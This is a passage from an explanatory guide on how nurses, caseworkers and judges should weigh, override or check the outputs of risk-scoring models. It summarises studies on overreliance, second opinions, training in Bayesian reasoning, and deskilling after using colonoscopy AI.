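A nurse or caseworker can follow the model's recommendation, override it, or find out more before deciding. Overriding the model improves the decision when the person has important information that the model lacks. But people also override good advice for weak reasons. Second opinions and prompts to think first can lead people to reject more of a model's wrong advice, but they often reject more of its correct advice too.

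### The decision in steps

A sensible order for one case is:

1. Form a first view from the patient, the phone call or the machine before looking at the output. It can be as brief as "probably stable".
2. Compare that view with the output. If both point to the same action, take it.
3. If they point to different actions, name the facts you have that the model lacks.
4. If there are none, follow the model. If they are strong enough, override it. If a quick check could settle the question, do the check first.

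The further the model's estimate is from the cutoff for action, the stronger the facts must be to justify overriding it. On the invented ward, a review is worth doing if the patient's chance of deteriorating is above 10%. Suppose a nurse wants to skip a review because of a fact that isn't among the model's inputs. The table shows how much more common that fact must be among patients who stay stable than among those who deteriorate to justify skipping the review, assuming the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

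| Chance on the display | How much more common the fact must be in stable patients |
|---|---|
| 14% | 1.5 times |
| 30% | 4 times |
| 60% | 13.5 times |

For example, the nurse may know that a patient with a fast pulse has just walked back from the bathroom. If such a walk is twice as common among stable patients as among the others, knowing about it lowers a 14% chance to about 8%, and the nurse can skip the review. It lowers a 30% chance only to about 18%, so the nurse should still do the review.

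The same reasoning can justify a review when there is no alert. If the display shows 4% and the nurse notices a sign that is five times as common in patients who deteriorate as in those who don't, the chance of deterioration rises to about 17%. A sign that is only twice as common raises it to about 8%, which isn't enough to justify a review. If the model already uses the sign, the nurse shouldn't count it again.

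A quick check is worth doing if its result could change the action. Suppose the nurse can let the patient at 14% rest and then repeat the pulse. This takes two minutes, and a full review takes ten. The repeat pulse is reassuring 60% of the time, which lowers the chance to 4%. Otherwise the chance rises to 29%, and the nurse does the review. If a missed patient counts as 10 reviews, the time spent and the risk of a miss add up to an average of 0.84 reviews when the nurse checks first, compared with 1 when the nurse reviews immediately. For a patient at 60%, a repeat pulse is unlikely to bring the chance below 10%, so the nurse should go straight to the review.

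### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which anyone would override a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Even a well-made formula can miss this, because broken legs are too rare for its data to show how they affect trips to the cinema.

The professor's broken leg justifies an override because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and it almost rules out the predicted event. Most of what staff know about a case is much weaker evidence. A caseworker's feeling that a mother sounded sincere on the phone is also missing from the model, but it may be a poor guide to whether her child is safe. Staff who treat every such impression as grounds for an override will override too often.

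Bail judges seem to do this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. To separate skill at judging risk from strictness, the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, the study compared those decisions with releasing the 70% with the lowest algorithm scores.

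Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released some of the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detained. The team used the behavior of those released defendants to estimate what the detained ones would have done.

When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

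The better and weaker judges overrode the model about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, and they had similar years of experience. The better judges seem to have done better because of which facts from outside the model they used. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, which is memorable news but almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do.

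### What a nurse can see that the score leaves out

Bedside signs are more promising grounds for an override. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with the original National Early Warning Score, the predecessor of NEWS2. The study used records of 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital for whom staff called a rapid response team between 2013 and 2018. Of these, 224 died within 24 hours of the team's arrival.

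The signs were jaundice, extra oxygen, cold skin, dry skin, laboured breathing, an altered mental state, ashen or bluish skin, and slow capillary refill (a pressed fingertip takes more than three seconds to regain its colour). A nurse can check all of them without equipment. Together they predicted death within a day with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the standard score.

Four of the signs (an altered mental state, laboured breathing, slow capillary refill and cold skin) did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.75. Two of the 520 patients with none of the four died within a day, as did 116 of the 857 with at least two.

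The standard score was poor at distinguishing the patients who died from those who survived because almost all of them were already very ill. It was 5 or more for 223 of the 224 who died, but also for 93% of the survivors. It would distinguish patients much better on an ordinary ward, where most score low. Sebat and colleagues also tested their formula on the same patients they fitted it to, which makes a formula look more accurate than it will be on new patients. They left out 29% of the calls because of missing data, and the hospital had trained its nurses for years to look for these signs.

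The result still supports the third step in the list above. The standard score includes oxygen and mental state, but not cold, mottled skin or laboured breathing. A nurse who finds two of these signs in a patient with a reassuring score has a good reason to call for help. If nurses keep overriding a score because of the same sign, the hospital should consider adding that sign to the score, so that spotting the problem doesn't depend on who is on shift.

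### How screeners explained away a score

The child-protection teams in Douglas County followed the first two steps by design. They discussed each report and reached a view before opening the risk score. Eiermann and colleagues recorded what happened after the teams saw the score.

Teams paid most attention to very high and very low scores, and called those in the middle "useless". Ignoring a middling score can be sensible, because it may not shift the estimated risk enough to change the decision. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years, and even those with the top score of 20 had only a 35% chance, so a middling score didn't mean an even chance.

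Staff questioned a score only when it differed from the team's view, and then they looked for faults in the score and seldom went back over their own reasoning. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed that a family's score would be 8, learned that it was 15, and stuck with 8. Another said of the scores, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

Staff mostly objected that the score depended too much on a family's history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or missed the context. Some objections rested on important facts that the model hadn't taken into account. In four cases, for example, the family was already in contact with a social worker or the parents already had a referral to a drug counsellor. Other objections were wrong. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family had only a drink-driving charge on record, but the model did not use parents' criminal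 records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they didn't know what data went into the score.

A high score changed the decision in two cases. In one, a team saw a score of 16 and reconsidered a child's cuts, which might have come from scratching. In the other, a caseworker saw a score of 20 and sought more information before deciding by messaging colleagues who were already investigating the family. The county had randomly assigned only some of the 207 reports to teams that could see the score, so the two changes came from fewer than 207 cases.

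Transcripts are good evidence of the reasons people give each other, though the staff knew that researchers were recording them. The study did not follow the children, so the transcripts can't show whether the decisions were right. A team that explained away a score of 19 may have spotted an exception or ignored a real danger.

### What happened when the scores were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether hotline workers were justified in overriding a risk score. After the county introduced the score in 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which covers 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the correct ones.

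Families with the highest scores were flagged, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers sent 66% of flagged families for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Workers seem to have chosen well, since social workers who visited the investigated families opened a case for more than half of those whose correct score was higher and 15% of the others.

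These workers may not have noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could hear the caller and open the original records, which the fault did not affect, and a worker who relied on those sources would often decide correctly whatever the score. But the workers did take the tool into account. After it was introduced, the investigation rate for families who qualified for a flag rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%.

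A longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* from 2022 also reports that whether the fault affected a family's score depended partly on the family's characteristics, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that affected the decision. It still finds that workers corrected most of the errors, though they tended slightly to follow the tool when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

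The Associated Press reported that Allegheny's social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, but that figure alone does not show whether they were right. The fault that made some scores wrong gives better evidence, because researchers can compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores.

Neither study shows whether children were safer. The best evidence on that is the randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, in which access to a score reduced injuries. Their calculations also suggest that workers and the score together would do better than the score alone. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most bail judges. One possible reason is that child-protection workers know the current allegation, an important fact that the scores leave out, while judges may know fewer such facts. The Allegheny workers had also learned to screen reports before the tool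 existed, and staff who have always had a score may be less able to work without one.

### When two outputs disagree

Sometimes two models disagree with each other. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, meaning that one model is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree in 68% of cases and are right in about 94% of those (64 ÷ 68). They disagree in the other 32%, and exactly one of them is right each time.

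This benefit shrinks if the models make the same mistakes.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| Partly shared | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

A second model adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. Models trained on the same records often share errors, and so do two tools that read the same instrument. The pump technician's trend graph and outlier detector may both raise the alarm because one sensor has failed. A hospital can check for this by counting how often both models were wrong about the same past patients. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 4% of cases. A rate well above that means their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

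The 94% figure can also be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose two independent models assess the ward's 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate. Each model flags 80% of those 50 patients and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| | Patients | Will deteriorate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the patient | 70 | 32 | 46% |
| Only one flags the patient | 320 | 16 | 5% |
| Neither flags the patient | 610 | 2 | 0.3% |

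The models are still right in 94% of the cases where they agree, but mostly because both correctly classify stable patients as stable. Fewer than half of the patients that both models flag go on to deteriorate. When the models disagree, the patient's chance of deteriorating is 5%, the same as before anyone ran either model, because these two models are equally reliable and their results cancel out. A nurse should then decide from what they can see at the bedside.

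A person can be a useful tiebreaker. In the yes-or-no example, suppose someone accepts the models' answer when they agree and decides alone when they disagree. If that person is right in 70% of the disputed cases, overall accuracy is 64% + 0.7 × 32% ≈ 86%, compared with 80% for one model. But disputed cases may also be the hardest for people, and someone who is right in only half of them gets 80%, no better than one model.

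### What second opinions did in experiments

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three online experiments. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that classified 15 of them correctly.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's answer to every question. The team took these answers from real online workers, chosen because they agreed with the AI often (77% of the time), about half the time, or rarely (30%). All three kinds of second opinion made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. Opinions from the workers who agreed most often reduced overreliance by 12 percentage points and increased underreliance by 6. People took longer when they saw opinions from the other two groups of workers, and accuracy didn't change significantly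 with any of the three.

Together, the two changes lower accuracy by about 1.6 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The 12-point fall applies only to the 25% of cases where the AI was wrong, while the 6-point rise applies to the 75% where it was right. With changes of this size, the second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

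The second opinions were also poor. Lu and colleagues' agreement rates imply that the three groups of workers were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time, so the last group did worse than guessing. Even when workers in the best group disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 57% of the time, so a participant with no view of their own should have followed it in every case. The best group also made many of the same errors as the AI. When they agreed with it, it was right 80% of the time, only slightly above its usual 75%.

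The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same opinions, but some participants were told that the opinions came from another AI. This label made no significant difference. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and two of those groups were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the first AI's answer.

The third experiment had 336 participants, and two of its three groups could click a button to ask for a second opinion. Having the button still raised underreliance, and this time it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Only about a third of the people who had the button used it.

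A later analysis of the people who did ask for opinions gave a more hopeful result. The team matched 31 people who had asked for opinions from the high-agreement workers with similar people who had no button for requesting them. The group that asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for the others, and underreliance did not rise significantly. But people chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The 44 people who asked for opinions from the low-agreement workers also showed less overreliance, but more underreliance.

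These participants also hurried. The median participant finished the first experiment in under three minutes, though the 20 reviews contained more than 5,600 words. Someone who has barely read a review can judge the advice by little except whether the advisers agree. A nurse who has examined the patient can ask a colleague who disagrees to explain why, and may learn a new fact. The experiments showed only a colleague's answer, without reasons.

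### Evidence for and against

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that software should show the evidence for and against each option when the user asks, and let the user weigh it, instead of recommending an answer. He argued that a recommendation encourages people to accept or reject a single answer, while the evidence helps them compare several.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested this with 375 people in Germany. They read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Some had no help, and the rest saw a recommended probability, the evidence, both, or buttons that revealed the evidence.

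The study scored each estimate by its squared distance from the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Display | Average score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, especially as each person judged only four cases. The difference in time is clearer, as all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than those with no help or only a recommendation. About 63% of the people with buttons opened the evidence in every case. When people described how they had decided, those with any kind of AI help mentioned fewer of the 20 facts than those without it, which suggests that they had left some of the thinking to the software.

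In an earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which Kornowicz describes, evidence for several options improved decisions without slowing people down. Participants sorted houses into three price bands using six facts, and some of the evidence was visible from the start. The evidence may have been easier to use because participants had fewer facts to read. Both experiments used members of the public, so they don't show whether a doctor choosing between two diagnoses would benefit.

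### Deciding before seeing the output

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with making people wait for the AI's answer and showing it only on request. They call these ways of slowing people down cognitive forcing. In an online experiment with 199 people, the methods reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The methods also helped more among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do least for those most inclined to accept an answer unchecked.

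Kornowicz notes that two of these designs, waiting and asking, reduced overreliance but did not improve overall performance. Lu and colleagues likewise describe such prompts as reducing overreliance but increasing underreliance. Second opinions involve the same trade-off, so the prompts are most useful when the model is often wrong or when following its errors does serious harm.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found a similar drawback in 2022, when they asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They may have felt less need to check an answer they had already committed to. The Douglas County teams were also reluctant to change their minds after reaching a view together.

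However, deciding first does not always make people keep a right answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion.

| | AI right (1,674 answers) | AI wrong (486 answers) | All (2,160 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 71% | 42% | 65% |
| Correct after the AI's suggestion | 80% | 26% | 68% |

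When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had started with. They also kept 281 of their 481 wrong answers when the AI was right. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points overall, but they would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 77.5% of the time. That fits the average result in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's suggestion first, so the experiment can't show whether answering alone first made people more independent.

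How people use their first answer may matter more than whether they give one. The radiologists and the Douglas County teams tended to defend theirs, while many of the people planning meals gave theirs up. A better prompt might ask for the main reason as well as the answer, so that when the output differs from their answer, people have a reason to check against it and not just a conclusion to defend or drop. For example, a caseworker who writes "investigate, because the teacher saw bruises" can check whether the model's data included the bruises. None of these experiments tested a prompt like this.

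With some displays, staff can't decide before seeing the model's output. A nurse who receives an alert sees the model's conclusion immediately, but can still examine the patient before opening the score and the reasons for it. In a screening meeting or a recruitment system, the software can hide the score until someone has entered a view.

### When time is short

The longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision may reduce it. Time pressure also makes it harder to think first about every case. If a nurse spends one extra minute forming a view on each of the ward's 135 alerts, that adds two and a quarter hours. A prompt to think first is worthwhile only if it prevents enough mistakes to justify that time.

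When staff are short of time, following the model more often can be the right response. Suppose a screening team has an hour for 20 reports and a full discussion takes five minutes, so it can fully discuss only 12. If it takes the reports in the order they arrived, the last 8 get no discussion, however uncertain they are. The team would do better to discuss reports with scores near the cutoff, where a new fact is most likely to change the decision, and follow the model on the rest.

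But the score leaves out the current allegation, so a team that uses only the score to choose which reports to discuss could skip one where it knows something vital. Someone should first read each new allegation and check whether anything in it would change the decision regardless of the score. At 30 seconds each, this takes 10 minutes for 20 reports and leaves time for 10 full discussions instead of 12.

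A ward nurse with four alerts and no time to think through each one can still check every patient for cold or mottled skin, laboured breathing and new confusion. If one of the four has two of these signs, the nurse should go to that patient first, even if another has a higher score.

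## Training the people who read the outputs

A nurse can learn in a minute that a sepsis score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of sepsis, but the lesson may not last or change what the nurse does when the model is wrong. Short courses improve people's answers on tests, but in one trial most of the gain was gone a month later. In another trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Practicing on the tool itself and seeing the right answer after each case looks more promising.

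### Six skills a trainer can check

It is hard to test whether someone "understands the risk score", so a trainer should list things a person can be seen to do.

| Skill | What the trainee does |
|---|---|
| State what the score predicts | Names the event, the period and the patients, and says whether the number is a probability, a rank or points |
| Turn an alert rate into false alarms | Works out how many of the next 20 alerts will probably be false |
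| Read the chart in use | Finds the patient or machine that differs, and says which direction is bad for each reading |
| Say what an explanation does not show | Explains that a listed reason may not be a cause, and that the list cannot show whether the score is right |
| Name information the model lacks | Gives two relevant facts about a case that the model did not use |
| Record a reason for an override | Writes down a fact that a colleague could check |

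A test item on false alarms could read: "In the next 12 hours, 1% of patients will deteriorate. The tool flags 90% of them and 9% of everyone else. It has just flagged a patient. How likely is this patient to deteriorate?" The answer is about 9%. Of 1,000 patients, 10 will deteriorate and the tool flags 9 of them, but it also flags 89 of the other 990, so 9 of its 98 alerts are right. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used the same numbers in a question about mammograms. Its wrong options were based on common mistakes, which here would give 1%, 90% and 81% (90 minus 9), so the trainer can see from a wrong answer what to correct.

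For charts, the trainer could show a parallel coordinates plot on which one patient's line drops steeply between the pulse and blood-pressure axes, and ask whether the patient's blood pressure has just fallen. The plot cannot show this, because all its readings come from the same moment.

To teach staff how to explain an override, the trainer could show three notes from a nurse who decided not to call a doctor after an alert: "clinical judgment", "patient looks well", and "pulse 118 straight after walking, 84 after five minutes' rest, skin warm". Only the third is adequate, because a colleague can check it and the hospital can later count how often that reason turned out to be good.

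### What short courses achieve

A two-hour session can teach people to read a chart they have never used. Srinivas, Firat and colleagues (2025), in *Mastery Learning Improves Performance on Complex Tasks on PCP Literacy Test*, taught parallel coordinates plots to 55 undergraduates in a data visualization course. The six modules ran from recognising the plot to criticising faulty plots and making new ones. Four of the modules included a practice test. In the mastery learning group, 27 students saw feedback on their answers and had to review the material and retake the test if they scored below 80%. The other 28 took the same tests without feedback and moved on regardless of their score.

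Both groups were good at recognising the plot, and the differences appeared on harder tasks. On two of the 12 questions about flawed plots, 64% and 61% of the mastery group answered correctly, compared with 47% and 33% of the others. With groups this small, the first gap could easily be chance, and the paper highlights these two questions because their gaps were large. The mastery group got feedback and extra practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The students took the final tests in the same session, so the results don't show what they remembered a month later. Thirteen of the 27 had to retake the practice test on flawed plots, so a ward that copies the method should expect about half its staff to repeat the hardest part.

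Courses on the arithmetic of alerts are supported by better evidence, including later tests. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to watch one of two 15-minute videos. One taught students to turn percentages into natural frequencies, which are counts of people such as 9 out of 98, and draw the counts as a tree. The other taught students to put the percentages into a formula. The table gives the share of questions the students answered correctly.

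| Video | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts on a tree | 69% (both groups) | 87% | 72% |
| Formula | 69% (both groups) | 86% | 68% |

Most of the gain seems to have disappeared within a month. The comparison over time is rough, because the questions changed, the first test had only two, and the 176 students who took the last test did so remotely. Among students who had never studied the subject, those who learned to use counts did better a month later than those who learned the formula (75% against 59%). The team decided to look at this subgroup after registering the trial, so the result is less secure than the main one. But it fits Ruscio's experiment in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, in which 113 students each learned by one of four methods. All four groups did equally well at first, but four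 weeks later the group that had learned the formula solved fewer problems.

In *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, Steib, Büchter and colleagues gave 515 law and medical students either one of four computer courses or no training, and tested them again after about eight weeks. The other two studies had no untrained group. All four courses helped. The most effective course used a "double tree", which divides the same people first by whether they are ill and then by whether they test positive. Students who had been good at mathematics generally learned more, but the double tree worked equally well for strong and weak students, which makes it a good choice for staff with mixed mathematical ability.

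Odds are quicker to work with than counts, but people make more mistakes with them. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a 2025 trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36% correctly worked out the chance of disease after a positive test when given counts, compared with 22% when given odds. Because even 36% is low, a hospital should print the calculated figure beside the alert ("about 14 of every 20 alerts are false") so that nobody has to work it out during a shift, and use the course to explain where it comes from.

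### Learning when the model is wrong

People can learn how far to trust an adviser by using it, but apparently only if they find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never in the first four conversations. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot went on to persuade them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

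Trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Nurses get some of this feedback from whether their patients deteriorate, though the outcome often comes after the shift has ended. Child-protection screeners may wait years for it. Training can give both groups this feedback by using past cases whose outcomes are known.

The trainer has to choose the training cases carefully. If a model is right 80% of the time, about one in nine random sets of 10 cases will contain no mistakes. The trainer should therefore include extra mistakes, but also tell staff how often the tool is right in normal use, because otherwise they may leave the session trusting it too little.

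Telling people in advance where a model fails may also help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ángel Cabrera and colleagues described an AI's typical errors to people working on three tasks, such as spotting fake reviews. The descriptions helped people catch some of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was more accurate.

General courses on using AI have a weaker record. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and found that some training in how to use GPT-4 did not protect them from its mistakes. About 84% of those working without AI solved the problem, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training.

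Longer courses may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. This group scored 73% on average and the other group 85%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial with 60 physicians that has the same limitation.

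Changing the display helped physicians who already had AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 of them judged six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave wrong advice on three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so either could account for the gain.

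### General literacy or practice on the tool

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing practice on the tool itself. At a teaching hospital in China, 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans attended an hour's lecture on diagnosing lung cancer, then a 25-minute workshop on 10 real cases. In half the workshops, each case came with an AI's outline and measurements of the suspicious spot, and the AI's estimate of the chance of cancer. The trainees then judged 30 new scans, half of them with the AI's help.

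| | Judged scans unaided | Judged scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% correct | 75.5% correct |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% correct | 81.3% correct |

Practising with the AI helped trainees both with and without it, and helped more when they still had it. Trainees who had practised with it rejected its advice less often than the others when it was right (16% against 23%) and about equally often when it was wrong (66% against 67%). This is what a trainer wants, but the figures for wrong advice come from only five scans. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%), so even the best group would have done slightly better by copying all its answers. The test came soon after the workshop, so this gain could also fade.

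No study described here compared a general course with the same number of hours of training on the tool itself, but the results suggest how to divide the time. The arithmetic of false alarms is the same for every tool, and Kim and colleagues found that students could apply it a month later to faulty products and tax returns, so staff need to learn it only once, with reminders. A general course cannot cover typical mistakes and missing data, because these differ from tool to tool.

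General literacy scores are also a poor way to choose who needs training. Among the industrial managers, self-rated data literacy did not clearly predict who did better with a chatbot or a dashboard, and people can overrate their own skills. In the chart course, students who got no feedback rated their confidence in recognising and interpreting the plots at about 6 out of 7, yet most missed both questions described above. Kim, Steib, He and their colleagues all tested what people could do, and a ward should do the same.

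### Losing the skill to judge unaided

Staff who use a model every day may get worse at judging without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some dates but not others. The study covers 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and counts only the examinations they did without the software. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

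The study was observational, and something other than the software may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed in ways the study could not adjust for. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce.

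Lost skill may not be the full explanation. In the same later months, the study's doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the software was on. If unaided skill had fallen and nothing else had changed, the software should have brought the rate back to at least 28.4%, unless it helped very little. The shortfall could be due to chance, busier doctors or patients with fewer growths. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

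Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before | With AI | After AI |
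|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the team found no lasting gain or loss in the less experienced group, though three of those doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, but the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

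The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the loss could still persist in a hospital that keeps using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, and calls that evidence an early signal.

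The kind of help probably matters too. In a second experiment by He and colleagues, trainees who had used the AI on 15 scans did better on the next 15, unaided, than trainees who had never used it. They contrast this with studies in which students got complete solutions to mathematics problems from a chatbot and did worse once they lost access. The scan software showed trainees what to look at and left the diagnosis to them. Beginners may therefore gain skill from such a tool even if experts lose some by relying on it. But the Norwegian trial, which gave both groups the same software, found no significant lasting change in either.

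### What unaided practice would cost

Staff who oversee a model have to catch its mistakes, so they need to be able to form a judgment without it. A nurse who can no longer recognise a deteriorating patient without a score has no grounds for overriding a low score. One of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre summed up the case for not worrying about lost skill as "who cares if more cancer is identified". Lost skill would matter only when the system was down if people with the software always did better than people without it.

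The obvious way to maintain doctors' unaided skill is to switch the software off for some patients. Suppose a less experienced doctor does 400 colonoscopies a year, 40 of them without the software. At the Norwegian detection rates, the doctor would find a polyp of 5 millimetres or more in about 3 fewer patients a year. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial, found a larger benefit, with adenomas detected in 59.1% of patients with the software and 46.6% without it. At those rates, the doctor would find adenomas in about 5 fewer patients a year. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, practising without the software would not have measurably reduced detection.

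On the invented ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, turning off alerts for one patient in ten would affect 100 of every 1,000 patients. Five of those 100 would deteriorate, and the tool would have flagged 4 of them. If a missed patient counts as 10 reviews, the ward would lose the equivalent of up to 26.5 reviews, or less if nurses noticed some of the 4 unaided. That is a large loss to accept for the sake of practice, and it would fall on the patients.

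Practising on past cases takes only staff time and leaves no patient without an alert. If each of 40 nurses judges 10 past cases every three months without seeing the score, at three minutes a case, this takes 20 hours a quarter. But nurses can't learn to notice cold skin or laboured breathing from a record on a screen. They can practise that by examining a current patient and writing down a first view before opening the score, with the alerts still switched on.

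### A plan for a ward or office

The first four steps below take about two hours and 40 minutes per person, slightly less than the three hours of training the Douglas County screeners had.

| Step | Time per person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Class on false alarms, using the ward's own figures as counts on a tree | 60 minutes | Tested on students, but much of the gain may fade within a month |
| Exercise on the ward's own charts, repeated until 80% of answers are right | 30 minutes, plus retakes | Tested on students with one kind of chart, on the same day only |
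| Twenty past cases with the tool, showing the outcome after each | 60 minutes | Partly tested, on chatbot users and on trainees reading scans |
| One page on where the tool fails and what data it lacks | 10 minutes | Tested on people doing other tasks |
| Short refresher after one month, then every three months | 15 minutes each | Reasonable, but nobody has tested the schedule |
| Ten past cases without the score every three months | 30 minutes each | Reasonable only |
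| First view before the score, and a checkable reason for each override | About a minute per case | Reasonable only, with mixed results for deciding first |

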